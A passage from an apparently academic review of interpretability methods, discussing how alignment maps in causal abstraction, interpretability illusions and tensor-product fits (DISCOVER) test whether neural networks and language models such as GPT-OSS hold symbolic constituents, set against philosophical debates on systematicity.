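The theorem guarantees only that a map exists. To see whether training can find one, Sutter and colleagues compared identity maps, which swap whole units; linear maps, which swap along rotated directions as DAS does; and non-linear maps, for which they used RevNets, neural networks in which every step is reversible.

The first experiment used the equality task and a three-layer network with 16 units per layer. With linear maps, the IIA for the two intermediate results fell substantially in the third layer, as in the original DAS study. A researcher might conclude that the network represents the two results separately at first and later merges them. With non-linear maps, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so the evidence for a change between layers disappeared. The most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80% even on networks with random weights.

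For one algorithm, IIA stayed around 50%, which is chance, with all three kinds of map. This algorithm keeps a copy of the first object instead of checking whether the first pair matches. The theorem suggests that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues investigated why they had not found one. A RevNet fitted 1,000 training swaps with over 99% accuracy but reached no more than 55% on 1.28 million. They concluded that the RevNet was probably too small to represent the complicated map in the proof.

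The second task was indirect object identification. The model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. Sutter and colleagues tested it on four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers also released copies from different stages of training.

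Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But non-linear maps also aligned the algorithm with the two smaller models, which have 31 and 70 million parameters. The alignment was perfect for all four sizes when the weights were random, and it was worse for the two small models after training. Training may have made the information in their states harder for the map to extract.

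These results go beyond the theorem, which requires a network that solves the task. The letter example suggests how they are possible. A random network's states still differ between sentences, so a flexible map can compute the order of the names from them. The map can then send each swapped state to one from which the network happens to output the right name. The network contributes little beyond distinct states for different sentences and some states that lead to each name.

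The 410M model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map had nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. The IIA of linear maps roughly followed the model's performance and was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn that intuition into a formal argument. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may supply some of the competence they are supposed to detect.

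### Networks with a known algorithm

In those experiments nobody knows which algorithm, if any, the network really uses. Sutter and colleagues therefore also trained networks to use a particular one. The input is three pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the middle pair matches and so does at least one of the others. There are two natural ways to compute this:

- And-Or-And checks whether the first and middle pairs both match, checks whether the middle and last pairs both match, and answers "true" if either check succeeds.
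- And-Or checks whether the middle pair matches, checks whether at least one of the other two does, and answers "true" if both checks succeed.

The And-Or-And and And-Or algorithms always give the same answer, so behaviour can't distinguish them. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the intermediate results of And-Or-And in its second layer, and another to store those of And-Or.

| Network trained to use | Linear map, correct algorithm | Linear map, other algorithm | Non-linear map |
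|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | about 100% | about 75% | nearly perfect for both |
| And-Or | about 100% | about 65% | perfect for both |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm in both cases, and non-linear maps did so in neither. This is the clearest evidence that we can learn little about how a network works from a high IIA with a flexible map. Linear maps also call for caution, because an algorithm that the network was not trained to use can still score 65% or 75%, as the third column shows. Many published alignments are imperfect, and a score in that range is weak evidence unless researchers also report how well the rival algorithms do.

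### Can a rock implement a program?

Philosophers have long asked what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. Geiger and colleagues trace one early answer to Hilary Putnam. On this view, a system implements a computation as long as its states can be mapped to the computation's states so that changes in one mirror changes in the other.

Putnam later argued that this makes implementation trivial. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can label its successive states over the next minute with the successive steps of any program. Under those labels, the rock runs the program. David Chalmers replied that the mapping must also hold for what the system would have done had it been in a different state. He also required the states to have parts. In what he called a combinatorial state automaton, each state is a list of values. A physical system implements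 the automaton only if it has a part for each value and those parts affect one another in the corresponding way.

In both the rock and the lookup network, every situation produces a unique state, so a mapping can attach any label to it. But interchange interventions meet Chalmers's first requirement, because researchers put the network into different states and observe what happens. The theorem shows that meeting this requirement isn't enough to single out one algorithm if the map also defines the parts.

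Chalmers's second requirement excludes the lookup network if a part must be a unit or a group of units. But then it also excludes the slanted letter code, [1.8, 2.6], which represents its first letter as a direction. If directions count as parts, we need a reason why curved surfaces or arbitrary labels don't. So we have to decide what counts as a part before we can use the definition of implementation to determine whether a vector has classical parts.

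Geiger and colleagues accept much of this. They explain implementation in terms of causal abstraction and warn that loosening the limits on the mapping may lead to too many claims about what a system represents.

### What each kind of map assumes

Each kind of map corresponds to a hypothesis about how networks represent variables. Identity maps match the privileged basis hypothesis, under which networks store variables in particular units, and linear maps match the linear representation hypothesis. Non-linear maps allow a variable to occupy a subspace of any shape.

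For each of four ways of encoding the letters CA, the table shows whether some map of each of the three kinds makes every swap of the first letter succeed. The third encoding, in which the second letter counts a tenth as much as the first, resembles the onion representations that Csordás and colleagues found. The fourth is the lookup code. The third and fourth both have a second number that later layers ignore.

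| State for CA | Identity map | Linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per letter: [3, 1] | yes | yes | yes |
| One direction per letter: [1.8, 2.6] | no | yes | yes |
| Letters of different magnitude: [3.1, 0] | no | no | yes |
| Arbitrary number: [4, 0] | no | no | yes |

A researcher who used only identity maps would conclude that three of these networks have no variable for the first letter. With only non-linear maps, they would conclude that all four have one, including the network that stores unrelated numbers. The choice of map therefore partly determines the answer about format before the experiment starts. It plays the same role as Cummins's choice between decimal and binary digits.

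Linear maps, like linear probes, can't distinguish the formats in the first two rows, which are the ones Fodor and McLaughlin disagreed about with Smolensky. Researchers therefore have to run the identity map as well. If linear maps fail and non-linear maps succeed, the network might have an orderly code like the one in the third row or an arbitrary code like the one in the fourth.

The problem with non-linear maps comes from causal abstraction itself, not from an unreliable training procedure. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) relies on the fact that if an algorithm abstracts a model, it also abstracts any reversible rewriting of that model. For example, we can rewrite [3, 1] as [1.8, 2.6] or [3.1, 0] without losing information. If we accept all reversible rewritings, causal abstraction can't distinguish formats.

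### Linear maps can mislead too

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps. This blocks the construction in the proof, since no rotation can replace φ for the lookup network. A swap along a single rotated direction moves the first number a fixed fraction of the way from the base's number to the source's, but it would have to move it the whole way when only the first letters differ and not at all when only the second letters differ.

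But *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, describes an "interpretability illusion" that affects linear subspaces. Suppose a model's state has three numbers, and the eater is either the octopus or the fish.

- The first number is 1 for the octopus and −1 for the fish, but later layers ignore it.
- The second is 0 for every ordinary input, but later layers would respond if it changed.
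- The third is also 1 for the octopus and −1 for the fish, and later layers use it.

The model answers "octopus" if the third number plus twice the second is positive, and "fish" if it is negative. The octopus gives [1, 0, 1] and the fish gives [−1, 0, −1]. If we swap in the fish's value along the direction halfway between the first two numbers, the octopus state becomes [0, −1, 1]. The total is now −1, so the model answers "fish", as it would if we had found its variable for the eater. But copying only the first number or only the second from the fish leaves the answer unchanged. The swap works because it uses the difference in the first number, which the model ignores, to change the second number, which is 0 for both animals.

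Makelov and colleagues regard the effect as an illusion because it vanishes when they patch only the part of the subspace that later layers can read. They expect such subspaces to be common in the MLP layers of transformers, which process each token's vector separately between the attention steps. They also acknowledge that such subspaces are in some sense an unavoidable result of linear algebra, and that it isn't clear that an explanation in terms of whole components should take precedence over one in terms of subspaces.

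*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) argues that these cases may come from particular ways of evaluating a subspace rather than a basic flaw in the method. It also argues that using directions that later layers ignore isn't a problem in itself, and that whether the result is an illusion depends on how one defines causation. The reply seems partly right. In the example, the model does have a variable for the eater, in the third number, and the swap only gets its location wrong. That error matters less for deciding whether a model has constituents at all than for mapping its circuit.

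*Parasite Features* (2026) describes a more serious case, in which the swap links two unrelated features. Sutter, Yao and colleagues imagine adding one unit to an ordinary English model. The unit records the subject's gender, and nothing else in the model uses it. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. If a researcher swapped "the man next to the counter" for "the woman next to the counter" along a direction halfway between that one and the new unit, the verb would shift from "is" towards "are". It would look as if the model made verbs agree with gender.

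A thorough test would expose this example, because a swap between two feminine subjects hardly changes the state, so the verb stays "is" where the invented rule requires "are". But Sutter, Yao and colleagues report that DAS found such features in practice, on a grammatical agreement task and a two-digit addition task. Their maps were linear and only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation, even with linear maps.

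### Complexity, controls and generalisation

Another reply is to accept any map but penalize complex ones. The slanted letter code needs a map with one angle, while the lookup code needs 72 separate choices for three letters and 456,300 for an alphabet of 26. Counting the bits needed to specify the map, as Voita and Titov do for probes, would keep us from mistaking the lookup code for the slanted one.

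Sutter and colleagues doubt that complexity can single out one algorithm, because there is no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies how much extra complexity. Research on probes left the same problem unresolved. Their objection is strongest when the competing algorithms are similar. For example, a single logical operation translates between the two equality circuits. A complexity penalty would slightly favour the direct reading, but it's hard to see why one operation should determine whether the network has a variable.

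Researchers can also compare a network with a random one of the same shape, much as Hewitt and Liang compare real labels with random ones. On the name task, non-linear maps fail this test because they align perfectly with random models, while linear maps do well. But the control only shows that training made a difference, not which of two algorithms the trained network uses.

Linear maps passed a stricter control, the networks trained to use And-Or-And or And-Or, but this control is biased in their favor. During training, Sutter and colleagues kept the alignment map fixed as the identity, which put the intermediate results into chosen groups of units. Identity and linear maps are suited to detecting results stored in that format. We should not expect them to do as well on a network trained to store the same results in a non-linear code, and the small GRUs that Csordás and colleagues studied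 show that training can produce such codes even when it isn't designed to.

Geiger and colleagues favour a reply based on generalisation. They think the question of which mappings to allow is best explored together with what the resulting explanation predicts. Sutter and colleagues provide some support for this. They describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, and they repeated the name task with completely different names in training and testing. The non-linear map then failed on the 410M model with random weights but still aligned perfectly with the fully trained model, and the linear map also did reasonably well on the trained model. So the perfect scores on random models probably depended on testing the map with names used in its training.

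New names are still a fairly easy test. The objects in the And-Or experiments were random vectors, so the test swaps contained objects absent from the maps' training data, yet the non-linear maps still fitted the wrong algorithm. Testing on new inputs rules out a map that memorises, but a map can also learn a general rule that converts one algorithm's variables into another's for every new object, like the rule that turns the second equality circuit into the first.

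A harder test is to find a variable in one task and use it in another without further fitting. Feng and Steinhardt's binding tags come close to meeting it. They estimated the tags by averaging, so there was no flexible map that could have learned the task. Tags from a task about fruits still worked in texts about people and countries, but tags from a task about biographies worked much worse, which suggests that the model's way of binding names to facts is only partly shared between tasks.

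## Replacing a model's vectors with a symbolic formula

An alignment map identifies only a few chosen variables in a network's vectors. Predicting the whole vector is a more demanding test. If a network encodes lists or sentences as tensor product representations, a formula with only the words and their positions as input should produce vectors that the rest of the network can use in place of its own.

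McCoy and colleagues carry out this test with a method called DISCOVER ("dissecting compositionality in vector representations"). *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) applied an early version to recurrent networks. The August 2026 paper covers four kinds of small network and seven language models.

### Fit, substitute and measure

McCoy and colleagues' running example is a recurrent network that reverses lists of letters. Its encoder compresses a list such as Q M Z into a vector of 64 numbers, and its decoder turns that vector into Z M Q. They trained ten copies of the network, and each reversed every list in a test set of new lists. The vector must therefore record which letters occur and where. They use DISCOVER to investigate how the vector does this.

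1. Choose the fillers and a role scheme. Here the fillers are the letters, and the roles might be "first", "second" and "third".
2. Write down the formula W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b. Each letter and each role has a single vector, and W and b are the same for all lists. With 20 numbers per letter and 20 per role, the grid has 400 numbers, which W compresses to 64.
3. Fit the formula. Training adjusts the letter vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's vector for each list is as close as possible to the encoder's. The network's own weights don't change, and training ignores its answers.
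4. Replace the encoder's vector with the formula's vector on new lists, and count how often the decoder writes the whole answer correctly. This share is the approximation accuracy.

A probe only has to find one property in a vector, whereas the formula has to supply everything the decoder needs. The formula also has little freedom once the researchers have chosen the roles. With left-to-right roles, for example, the formula's vector for Q M Z, minus its vector for Q S, plus its vector for V S, must equal its vector for V M Z, because V S and Q S differ only in their first letter.

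A flexible map can align the network that numbers letter pairs in an arbitrary order with any algorithm that solves its task. The formula is stricter because it requires a given change of letter to add the same amount whatever the other letter is. If BA is 2, CA is 4 and BB is 7, then changing the second letter from A to B adds 5, so CB must be 9. An arbitrary numbering will almost always break this pattern somewhere, and the fit will fail.

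### Role schemes for lists of letters

Researchers have to guess the roles, so McCoy and colleagues compared five schemes. The table shows the role each scheme gives to each letter of Q M Z C, and how many roles it needs for lists of up to six letters.

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | first | second | third | fourth | 6 |
| Right-to-left | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last | 6 |
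| Bidirectional | 0 before, 3 after | 1 before, 2 after | 2 before, 1 after | 3 before, 0 after | 21 |
| Wickelroles | start, M | Q, Z | M, C | Z, end | 729 |
| Bag-of-words | present | present | present | present | 1 |

Wickelroles, named after the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren, identify a letter's position by its two neighbours. Rumelhart and McClelland used them in a 1986 network that learned the English past tense. Bag-of-words gives every letter the same role, so it corresponds to the hypothesis that the network doesn't encode order.

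The bidirectional formula scored at least 99.98% on each of the ten list-reversing networks. The right-to-left formula did nearly as well and the left-to-right formula did badly, which makes sense because a letter's distance from the end of the list determines its position in the reversed list.

The same comparison covered two more tasks, copying a list and interleaving letters from its two ends (Q M Z V R becomes Q R M V Z). It also covered three more architectures, including a standard transformer and a "bottleneck" transformer whose decoder can read only the vector at the first letter. The bottleneck transformer therefore has to combine the letters into one vector, while a standard transformer can keep each letter in its own. Bidirectional roles averaged 97.3% for the bottleneck transformer on reversal and over 99% for each of the other 11 combinations of task and architecture.

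The extra adjustable numbers in formulas with more roles don't explain these results. The 729 Wickelroles did worse than the 21 bidirectional roles in every combination. Wickelroles are at a disadvantage because they can't distinguish a few lists, such as AABAAA and AAABAA. But the left-to-right and right-to-left schemes don't have this problem and use six roles each, and their scores still often differed greatly.

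The task also affects what a network encodes. When the researchers trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task whose result doesn't depend on input order, the bag-of-words formula fitted fairly well. Bidirectional roles still fitted better for most architectures, so those networks kept some information about order that they didn't need.

A good fit shows that the formula contains everything the decoder uses, but the network may encode less than the formula. If a network used only left-to-right roles, the bidirectional formula would still fit it perfectly, by giving the same vector to all roles with the same number of letters before them. Left-to-right roles fail on the reversing networks, which rules out that scheme there. But the success of bidirectional roles doesn't show that these networks keep track of both ends. To test that, researchers would have to simplify the formula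 until its accuracy fell. McCoy and colleagues don't do this, because they want to know whether any TPR fits.

### The full stop in seven language models

The seven language models include GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-OSS-20b. Each model read lists or sentences, and the researchers took the vector at the final full stop from five of the model's layers.

A language model has no decoder that reproduces a sentence from this one vector, so the researchers trained one. An output counted only if every word was right. The decoder recovered every simple sentence, such as "The spy helped the poet." It typically recovered over 85% of lists of three to five nouns and over half of a set of complex sentences with passives and subordinate clauses.

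Then they gave the decoder the formula's vectors. When the formula used the roles subject, verb and object, the decoder again recovered every simple sentence. On lists, vectors built with the 12 bidirectional roles did about as well as the models' own. A scheme with 301 roles, which identified each noun by the preceding noun, did much worse.

The complex sentences, unlike the simple ones, separate grammar from word order. Roles based on word order fitted their vectors far better than roles based on a grammatical analysis. The researchers suspected that their decoder favoured word order because it had to write the words in order, so they trained new decoders to write syntax trees. Word order still fitted better. The vector at the full stop seems to record mainly word order, from which a decoder can work out the grammar. This doesn't contradict Hewitt and Manning's evidence for syntax, which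 came from the vectors of the words themselves.

### Six tasks in GPT-OSS

The researchers had trained the decoder themselves, so the full-stop results don't show whether a language model uses the structure. To find out, McCoy and colleagues replaced GPT-OSS's vectors while it was solving problems.

| Task | What GPT-OSS has to do |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Work out expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3 |
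| Syllogisms | Pick the conclusion that follows from two premises about groups of people |
| Code execution | Apply one of two short Python functions to one of two lists |
| Passivisation | Turn an active sentence into a passive one |
| Tense | Turn a past-tense sentence into the present, with singular and plural verbs in the right places |
| Questions | Turn a statement into a yes/no question |

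For each task, they fitted a separate formula to each of 25 layers. They then replaced the input tokens' vectors at all those layers with the formulas' vectors, except for instructions that were the same in every prompt. GPT-OSS had to write its answer using the replacement vectors.

Some of the role schemes treated each token's vector as encoding only that token, while others treated it as also encoding all the tokens before it. The best scheme was of the second kind and used task-specific positions. In "The spy helped the poet", for instance, it treats the vector at "poet" as a sum of five contributions, one for each word so far. The role of "spy" in this sum combines the subject position of "spy" with the object position of "poet", so "spy" can contribute differently to the vectors of different later words.

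This scheme was the most accurate on all six tasks. It fell furthest below GPT-OSS's normal accuracy in arithmetic, by 2.36%. GPT-OSS normally gets 76% of the syllogisms right, 94% of the passives and over 96% of the items in each of the other tasks.

These scores count correct answers, so they don't show whether GPT-OSS makes the same mistakes with the formula's vectors as with its own. This matters most for syllogisms, where the model makes many mistakes.

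The formula also describes how GPT-OSS stores a problem but reveals little about how it solves one. It adds up a separate contribution for each earlier token, so it has no term that depends jointly on two numbers, such as the product of −6 and 3. If GPT-OSS calculates −18 while reading the problem, the formula leaves that result out, and GPT-OSS has to calculate it again while writing the answer. Evidently, either it can usually do so or it doesn't calculate the product that early. McCoy and colleagues claim only that networks' vectors have the structure of tensor products, not that networks compute tensor products.

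### Editing one part of the sum

Because the formula is a sum, researchers can change one part of a structure by subtracting one filler-role pair's contribution and adding another's. In the slanted letter code, C contributes [2.4, 1.8] in first position and B contributes [1.6, 1.2]. Replacing C with B in the code for CA, which is [1.8, 2.6], gives [1.8, 2.6] − [2.4, 1.8] + [1.6, 1.2] = [1.0, 2.0], the code for BA.

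Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2020) introduced this kind of edit, which they call constituent surgery, in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*. They found that it changed a network's output as their analysis predicted. Distributed alignment search also edits directions in a vector, but it adjusts those directions until the swaps produce the right outputs. Constituent surgery takes its edits from a formula fitted only to the vectors. When such an edit works, the behaviour can't have come from the search for the edit, as it sometimes does with flexible alignment maps.

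McCoy and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy for these edits on the small letter networks. For GPT-OSS, they tried 31 types of edit with 100 examples each, and the average accuracy was 0.903. The table gives some of the types they describe in detail.

| Edit to GPT-OSS's vectors | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Change a number in an arithmetic problem | 0.978 |
| Swap the positions of two numbers | 0.978 |
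| Change an item in a Python list | 0.99 |
| Change which function the code calls | 0.95 |
| Move a letter from one list to another | 0.950 |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 0.980 |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 0.958 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 0.892 |

In one example of the first type, the researchers gave GPT-OSS the expression −2 + 3 × −4, which equals −14. When they changed the 3 to an 8 in the model's vectors, it output −34, the value of −2 + 8 × −4. Most of the types in the table did better than the overall average, so some others must have done worse.

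Moving an adjective is a stronger test of structure than replacing a number, because the words stay the same. While GPT-OSS processed "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtracted the vector for "polite" as object adjective and added the vector for "polite" as subject adjective. The model then behaved as if the economists were the polite ones.

Each of these edits changed the vectors at many tokens, because under the formula every later token also encodes the edited word. When the researchers edited only the word's own token, replacing one word with another still worked almost as well, but moving a word to another position worked much less often. They conclude that GPT-OSS stores a word's identity mostly at that word and spreads information about structure over many tokens. The finding about word identity partly reflects the architecture, which gives each token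 its own vector from the start.

The edits might have changed only the order of the words and not the grammatical structure. To check, the researchers compared two ways of moving an adjective from fifth to eighth place:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

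If GPT-OSS's vectors record only word order, the edit for one sentence should also work on the other. In eight such comparisons, edits applied to the right kind of sentence succeeded at least 94% of the time. Of the 16 mismatched edits (two per comparison), twelve succeeded at most 7% of the time. The other four, all in sentences with relative clauses, succeeded between 38% and 61% of the time. So GPT-OSS represents grammatical positions, but some may not be fully distinct.

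### Pairs left out of the fit

A close fit doesn't rule out a network that has an unrelated vector for every pairing of a word with a position. If every filler and every role has its own dimension, the tensor product of any pair is a grid with a 1 in that pair's cell and 0 elsewhere. W can then assign an arbitrary vector to each cell, which makes the formula a lookup table of pairs.

To detect this, McCoy and colleagues left some pairs out of the fit. In the slanted letter code, if the training examples never have C in second place, the fit can still learn that C counts as 3 from lists that begin with C, and it can learn the vector of the second role, [−0.6, 0.8], from A and B. It then predicts that C in second place contributes 3 × [−0.6, 0.8] = [−1.8, 2.4], so the code for AC is [0.8, 0.6] + [−1.8, 2.4] = [−1, 3], which is correct. If the network had an unrelated vector for each pair, the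 fit could not predict the vector for C in second place from the other examples.

The formula's success rate has to exceed what guessing could achieve. Suppose the list is A M C D Q W, and the fitting data never had A in first place, C in third or D in fourth. A formula that had only memorised the letter-position pairs it was fitted on could still place M, Q and W correctly. At best, it would then have to guess the order of the other three letters, with a one in six chance of being right. With n new pairs in a list, the baseline is 1/n!, which is 50% for two new pairs, 17% for three, 4% for four and under 1% for five. This baseline is generous because it assumes that the decoder can still tell which letters the list contains.

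The researchers tested this reasoning on two networks whose codes they had designed. One encoded lists as TPRs, and the other used a random vector for each pairing of a letter with a role. Both copied lists with over 99% accuracy. DISCOVER fitted both well when the test lists had only familiar pairs, so an ordinary fit couldn't distinguish them. When the lists had new pairs, it still fitted the TPR network well but failed completely on the other.

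On the trained networks, the formula generally did much better than the baseline. The exceptions were the standard transformer trained on interleaving, the first layer of some language models, and GPT-OSS doing arithmetic. In arithmetic, accuracy with two new pairs was 43% on the examples the researchers used for tuning, below the 50% baseline.

To make the test work, McCoy and colleagues also added a penalty that pushes the formula to use as few dimensions as possible for its filler and role vectors, which discourages it from becoming a lookup table. On examples with five new pairs, again from the tuning set, three language models scored 0% without the penalty and 86–90% with it. Without the penalty, a researcher might have concluded that these models store a separate vector for every pairing, so failing this test is weaker evidence than passing it.

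A successful replacement shows that the vectors for different pairs follow a regular pattern, but not that the network has a general rule for producing them. The researchers withheld the pairs when fitting the formula but not when training the network, and training can arrange separate vectors in a regular pattern, as it does in word2vec. For this reason, McCoy and colleagues left the codes of their two test networks random.

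### Which formats a good fit separates

DISCOVER can distinguish between some of the formats a system might use for the octopus sentences. If a system has an unrelated code for each whole sentence, the formula won't fit. If it has unrelated vectors for "fish as subject" and "fish as object", the formula can fit but should fail on new pairs. DISCOVER can't distinguish a system that combines a fish vector with a role vector from one that keeps the words in separate slots, because concatenation is a special case of the TPR.

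The same is true of other ways to combine a filler with a role, known together as vector symbolic architectures. McCoy and colleagues note that all the major ones are special cases of the formula. The tensor product of a filler [a, b] and a role [c, d] contains the four products ac, ad, bc and bd.

- Holographic Reduced Representations, proposed by Tony Plate in 1991, combine the two vectors into [ac + bd, ad + bc]. W can produce this by adding up the four products in pairs.
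- Multiply-Add-Permute, proposed by Ross Gayler in 1998, multiplies the vectors number by number to get [ac, bd]. W can produce this by keeping two of the products and dropping the others.

So if the formula fits, the model could be using any of these schemes. The formula also fits the letter version of the onion code, where CA is 3.1 and a linear probe can't reliably read the second letter, so a good fit doesn't even show that a linear step can recover the constituents.

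McCoy and colleagues don't regard this as a problem, since they aren't committed to a particular scheme. They want to show that networks multiply fillers by roles and add the results. They compare W to the conversion between feet and metres, which doesn't change a person's height. That comparison is fair if the question is whether a network's codes have a systematic structure. But for Fodor and McLaughlin, whether the constituents are present at all can depend on a rotation, and W removes that difference.

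Zhang and McCoy argue in their companion paper that TPR structure explains the successes of several existing interpretability methods. If they are right, those successes are probably just as compatible with the other schemes in this family.

### The case for limitivism

McCoy and colleagues argue that their results support limitivism over eliminativism and implementationism. A symbolic formula can replace a network's vectors with little loss, which they take as evidence against eliminativism, but the loss is rarely zero, which they take as evidence against implementationism. They think the average accuracy of 0.903 on edits to GPT-OSS suggests that the model has something close to symbols but doesn't treat them exactly as a symbol system would.

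Their most striking evidence comes from the complex sentences. They trained the decoder only on GPT-OSS's own vectors, and it reproduced 71% of the sentences exactly from the model's middle-layer vectors at the full stop. It reproduced 96% from the formula's vectors, even though it had not been trained on them. They suggest that GPT-OSS's vectors have an imperfect symbolic structure, that the decoder learned to rely on this structure, and that the formula provides a cleaner version.

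The letter code shows how this can happen. Suppose a network's vector for CA should be [1.8, 2.6] but is [1.4, 2.2]. Unbinding the first letter gives 1.4 × 0.8 + 2.2 × 0.6 = 2.44, which is closer to B than to C, so a decoder writes BA. If such errors cancel out over many lists, fitting the formula will still find the right letter and role vectors. The formula then produces [1.8, 2.6] for CA, and the decoder writes CA.

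This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't require limitivism. The formula receives the correct words and positions as input, while GPT-OSS has to gather them from earlier tokens and may lose some. If GPT-OSS's vector has lost a noun, the formula's vector still includes it. So the 96% shows that the decoder reads this kind of code well, and the 25-point gap measures how much the full-stop vector departs from the code in ways that cause decoding errors. The numbers don't show whether those departures affect GPT-OSS's own behavior. GPT-OSS can also attend to the earlier words, so it may not need a complete record of the sentence at the full stop.

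The 0.903 also has more than one explanation. An edit can fail because GPT-OSS's symbols are only approximate, or because the roles McCoy and colleagues chose don't quite match the ones GPT-OSS uses. They assume, for example, that every layer encodes the same filler-role pairs, which they acknowledge is probably wrong.

The mismatched edits are better evidence for limitivism than the average accuracy, because they show a systematic departure that affects the model's behaviour. In some sentences with relative clauses, an edit for one grammatical position worked about half the time in a sentence that called for another. We would expect this if the two roles overlap, but not in a system with fully distinct symbols. The bell curve that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in Gemma is stronger evidence, because it predicts which wrong answers the model will give.

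### How a classicist and an eliminativist could read the numbers

A classicist could treat the high accuracies as confirmation of Fodor and Pylyshyn's prediction about successful networks, since the formula describes a symbol system. The errors would then be faults in how the network implements that system, and they would no more make its symbols approximate than smudges on a printed page make the letters approximate.

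DISCOVER also doesn't supply the explanation of systematicity that Goodale and Mascarenhas find missing from neural networks. It shows that trained networks have structured vectors but not why training produces them, a question McCoy and colleagues leave to future work. They provide some evidence that the outcome is reliable, since bidirectional roles fitted networks from four architectures, each trained ten times on three tasks. But those tasks all required order, and networks relied on order much less on the sorting task. McCoy and colleagues also allow that networks may acquire symbolic structure only because symbol users, such as people writing sentences or programs, produced their training data, an explanation a classicist would welcome.

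An eliminativist could accept all the numerical results and still deny that the formula describes how GPT-OSS works. According to McCoy and colleagues, eliminativists expect symbolic theories to be useful at times, so good approximations don't refute them. The formula also fits on one line but needs many fitted weights. For GPT-OSS, W maps a grid of 5,000 numbers to a vector of 2,880, which takes over 14 million weights per layer, and the researchers fitted a new set for every task. For code execution, the best scheme had 3,771 roles. An eliminativist could call the formula an elaborate statistical summary of the model's vectors.

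The best evidence against this objection is that the formula predicted the vectors for pairs withheld from the fit, which a mere summary would not be expected to do. The edits also count against it, since they changed GPT-OSS's answers in the way the symbolic description predicts. But both results apply only to the kinds of input the researchers tested. McCoy and colleagues point out that a simple symbolic program could perform the tasks perfectly. Ordinary language mixes such regularities with much that no known program captures.

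*Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* defends a connectionist view that fits these results well. It argues that people learn classical symbol manipulation with effort, and that both people and neural networks can learn to internalise approximations of external symbol systems, such as computer programs. On this view, we should expect a network to have nearly symbolic codes for arithmetic and Python, and finding them tells us little about how it handles everything else. The essay attributes the success of neural networks to their flexibility, which lets them learn both regular and irregular structure. To test this view against limitivism, researchers would have to fit the formula to ordinary text, where nobody has a complete list of the roles to try.

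## Whether structure can be found without proposing it first

Before McCoy and colleagues could fit their formula, they had to decide which roles to try. Researchers who run interchange interventions have to write down an algorithm before they can look for it. Other researchers have built methods that search for structure without such a proposal. Independence from the researcher's scheme can mean three things here:

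1. No hypothesis: the researcher can run the method without saying what structure to expect.
2. Risk: the researcher proposes a structure, but the network could turn out not to have it.
3. Selection: several structures compete, and a rule that the researcher fixed beforehand picks the winner.

Cummins argued that several ways of dividing up a domain can each support a true claim of systematicity. Answering him requires a reason to prefer one division over the others. Passing a test that could have failed doesn't provide one, because a test for decimal digits and a test for binary digits can both pass. Searching without a hypothesis doesn't provide one either, because a search written to consider only variables with ten values will return decimal digits no matter who runs it. Even a rule for choosing between divisions can only choose among the candidates it is given, so comparing verbs, subjects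 and objects will never reveal the difference between "drench" and "throw". The best answer to Cummins would therefore be a fixed rule applied to a very large set of candidates, including ones that nobody has thought of.

### Measuring compositionality with a supplied tree

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, proposed a score for how compositional a network's representations are, called tree reconstruction error.

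1. Someone supplies a tree for each input that shows how it is built from basic parts. For a picture of a blue triangle, the parts are "blue" and "triangle".
2. The researcher chooses a rule for combining two vectors, such as addition, and a measure of distance.
3. An optimiser looks for one vector per part, so that combining them according to the tree comes as close as possible to the network's own vectors.
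4. The average remaining distance is the score. Zero means that the representations are perfectly compositional.

This procedure can give a negative result, since a network with arbitrary codes will produce a large error. But it doesn't search for the trees. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) applies the measure to phrases in language models and uses annotated syntax to divide each phrase.

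Andreas calls some prior commitment to a restricted combination rule "essentially inevitable", because an optimiser that can choose any rule can fit representations that have no structure. For the network that numbers letter pairs in an arbitrary order, we can declare that B combined with A gives 2, that C combined with A gives 4, and so on. The error is then zero, although the numbering has no structure. We can do this whenever every input has its own tree. Unrestricted alignment maps make success just as easy.

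### A network that learns its own roles

Soulos and colleagues kept the tensor product formula but let a second network choose the roles, in order to explain a GRU they had trained on SCAN's random split. The GRU compressed each command into a vector of 100 numbers, which a decoder turned into actions, and it got 98.47% of the test commands right. The researchers also designed six role schemes by hand. When the decoder received vectors built with the best of these, Wickelroles, it produced the right actions 44% of the time. The other five reached at most 11%.

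The second network, the Role Learner (ROLE), reads the whole command and assigns each word a set of weights over 50 role vectors, which have no meaning at the start. The word's role is the weighted average of these vectors. A penalty pushes the weights towards a single role per word and discourages two words in a command from sharing one. The formula then binds the words to their roles and adds up the results. Training brings this sum close to the GRU's vector without giving ROLE the correct actions.

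The decoder got 94.83% of the commands right from the resulting vectors. When the researchers rounded the weights to one role per word and refitted the formula to those roles, the decoder still got 92.44% right. ROLE used only 16 of its 50 roles.

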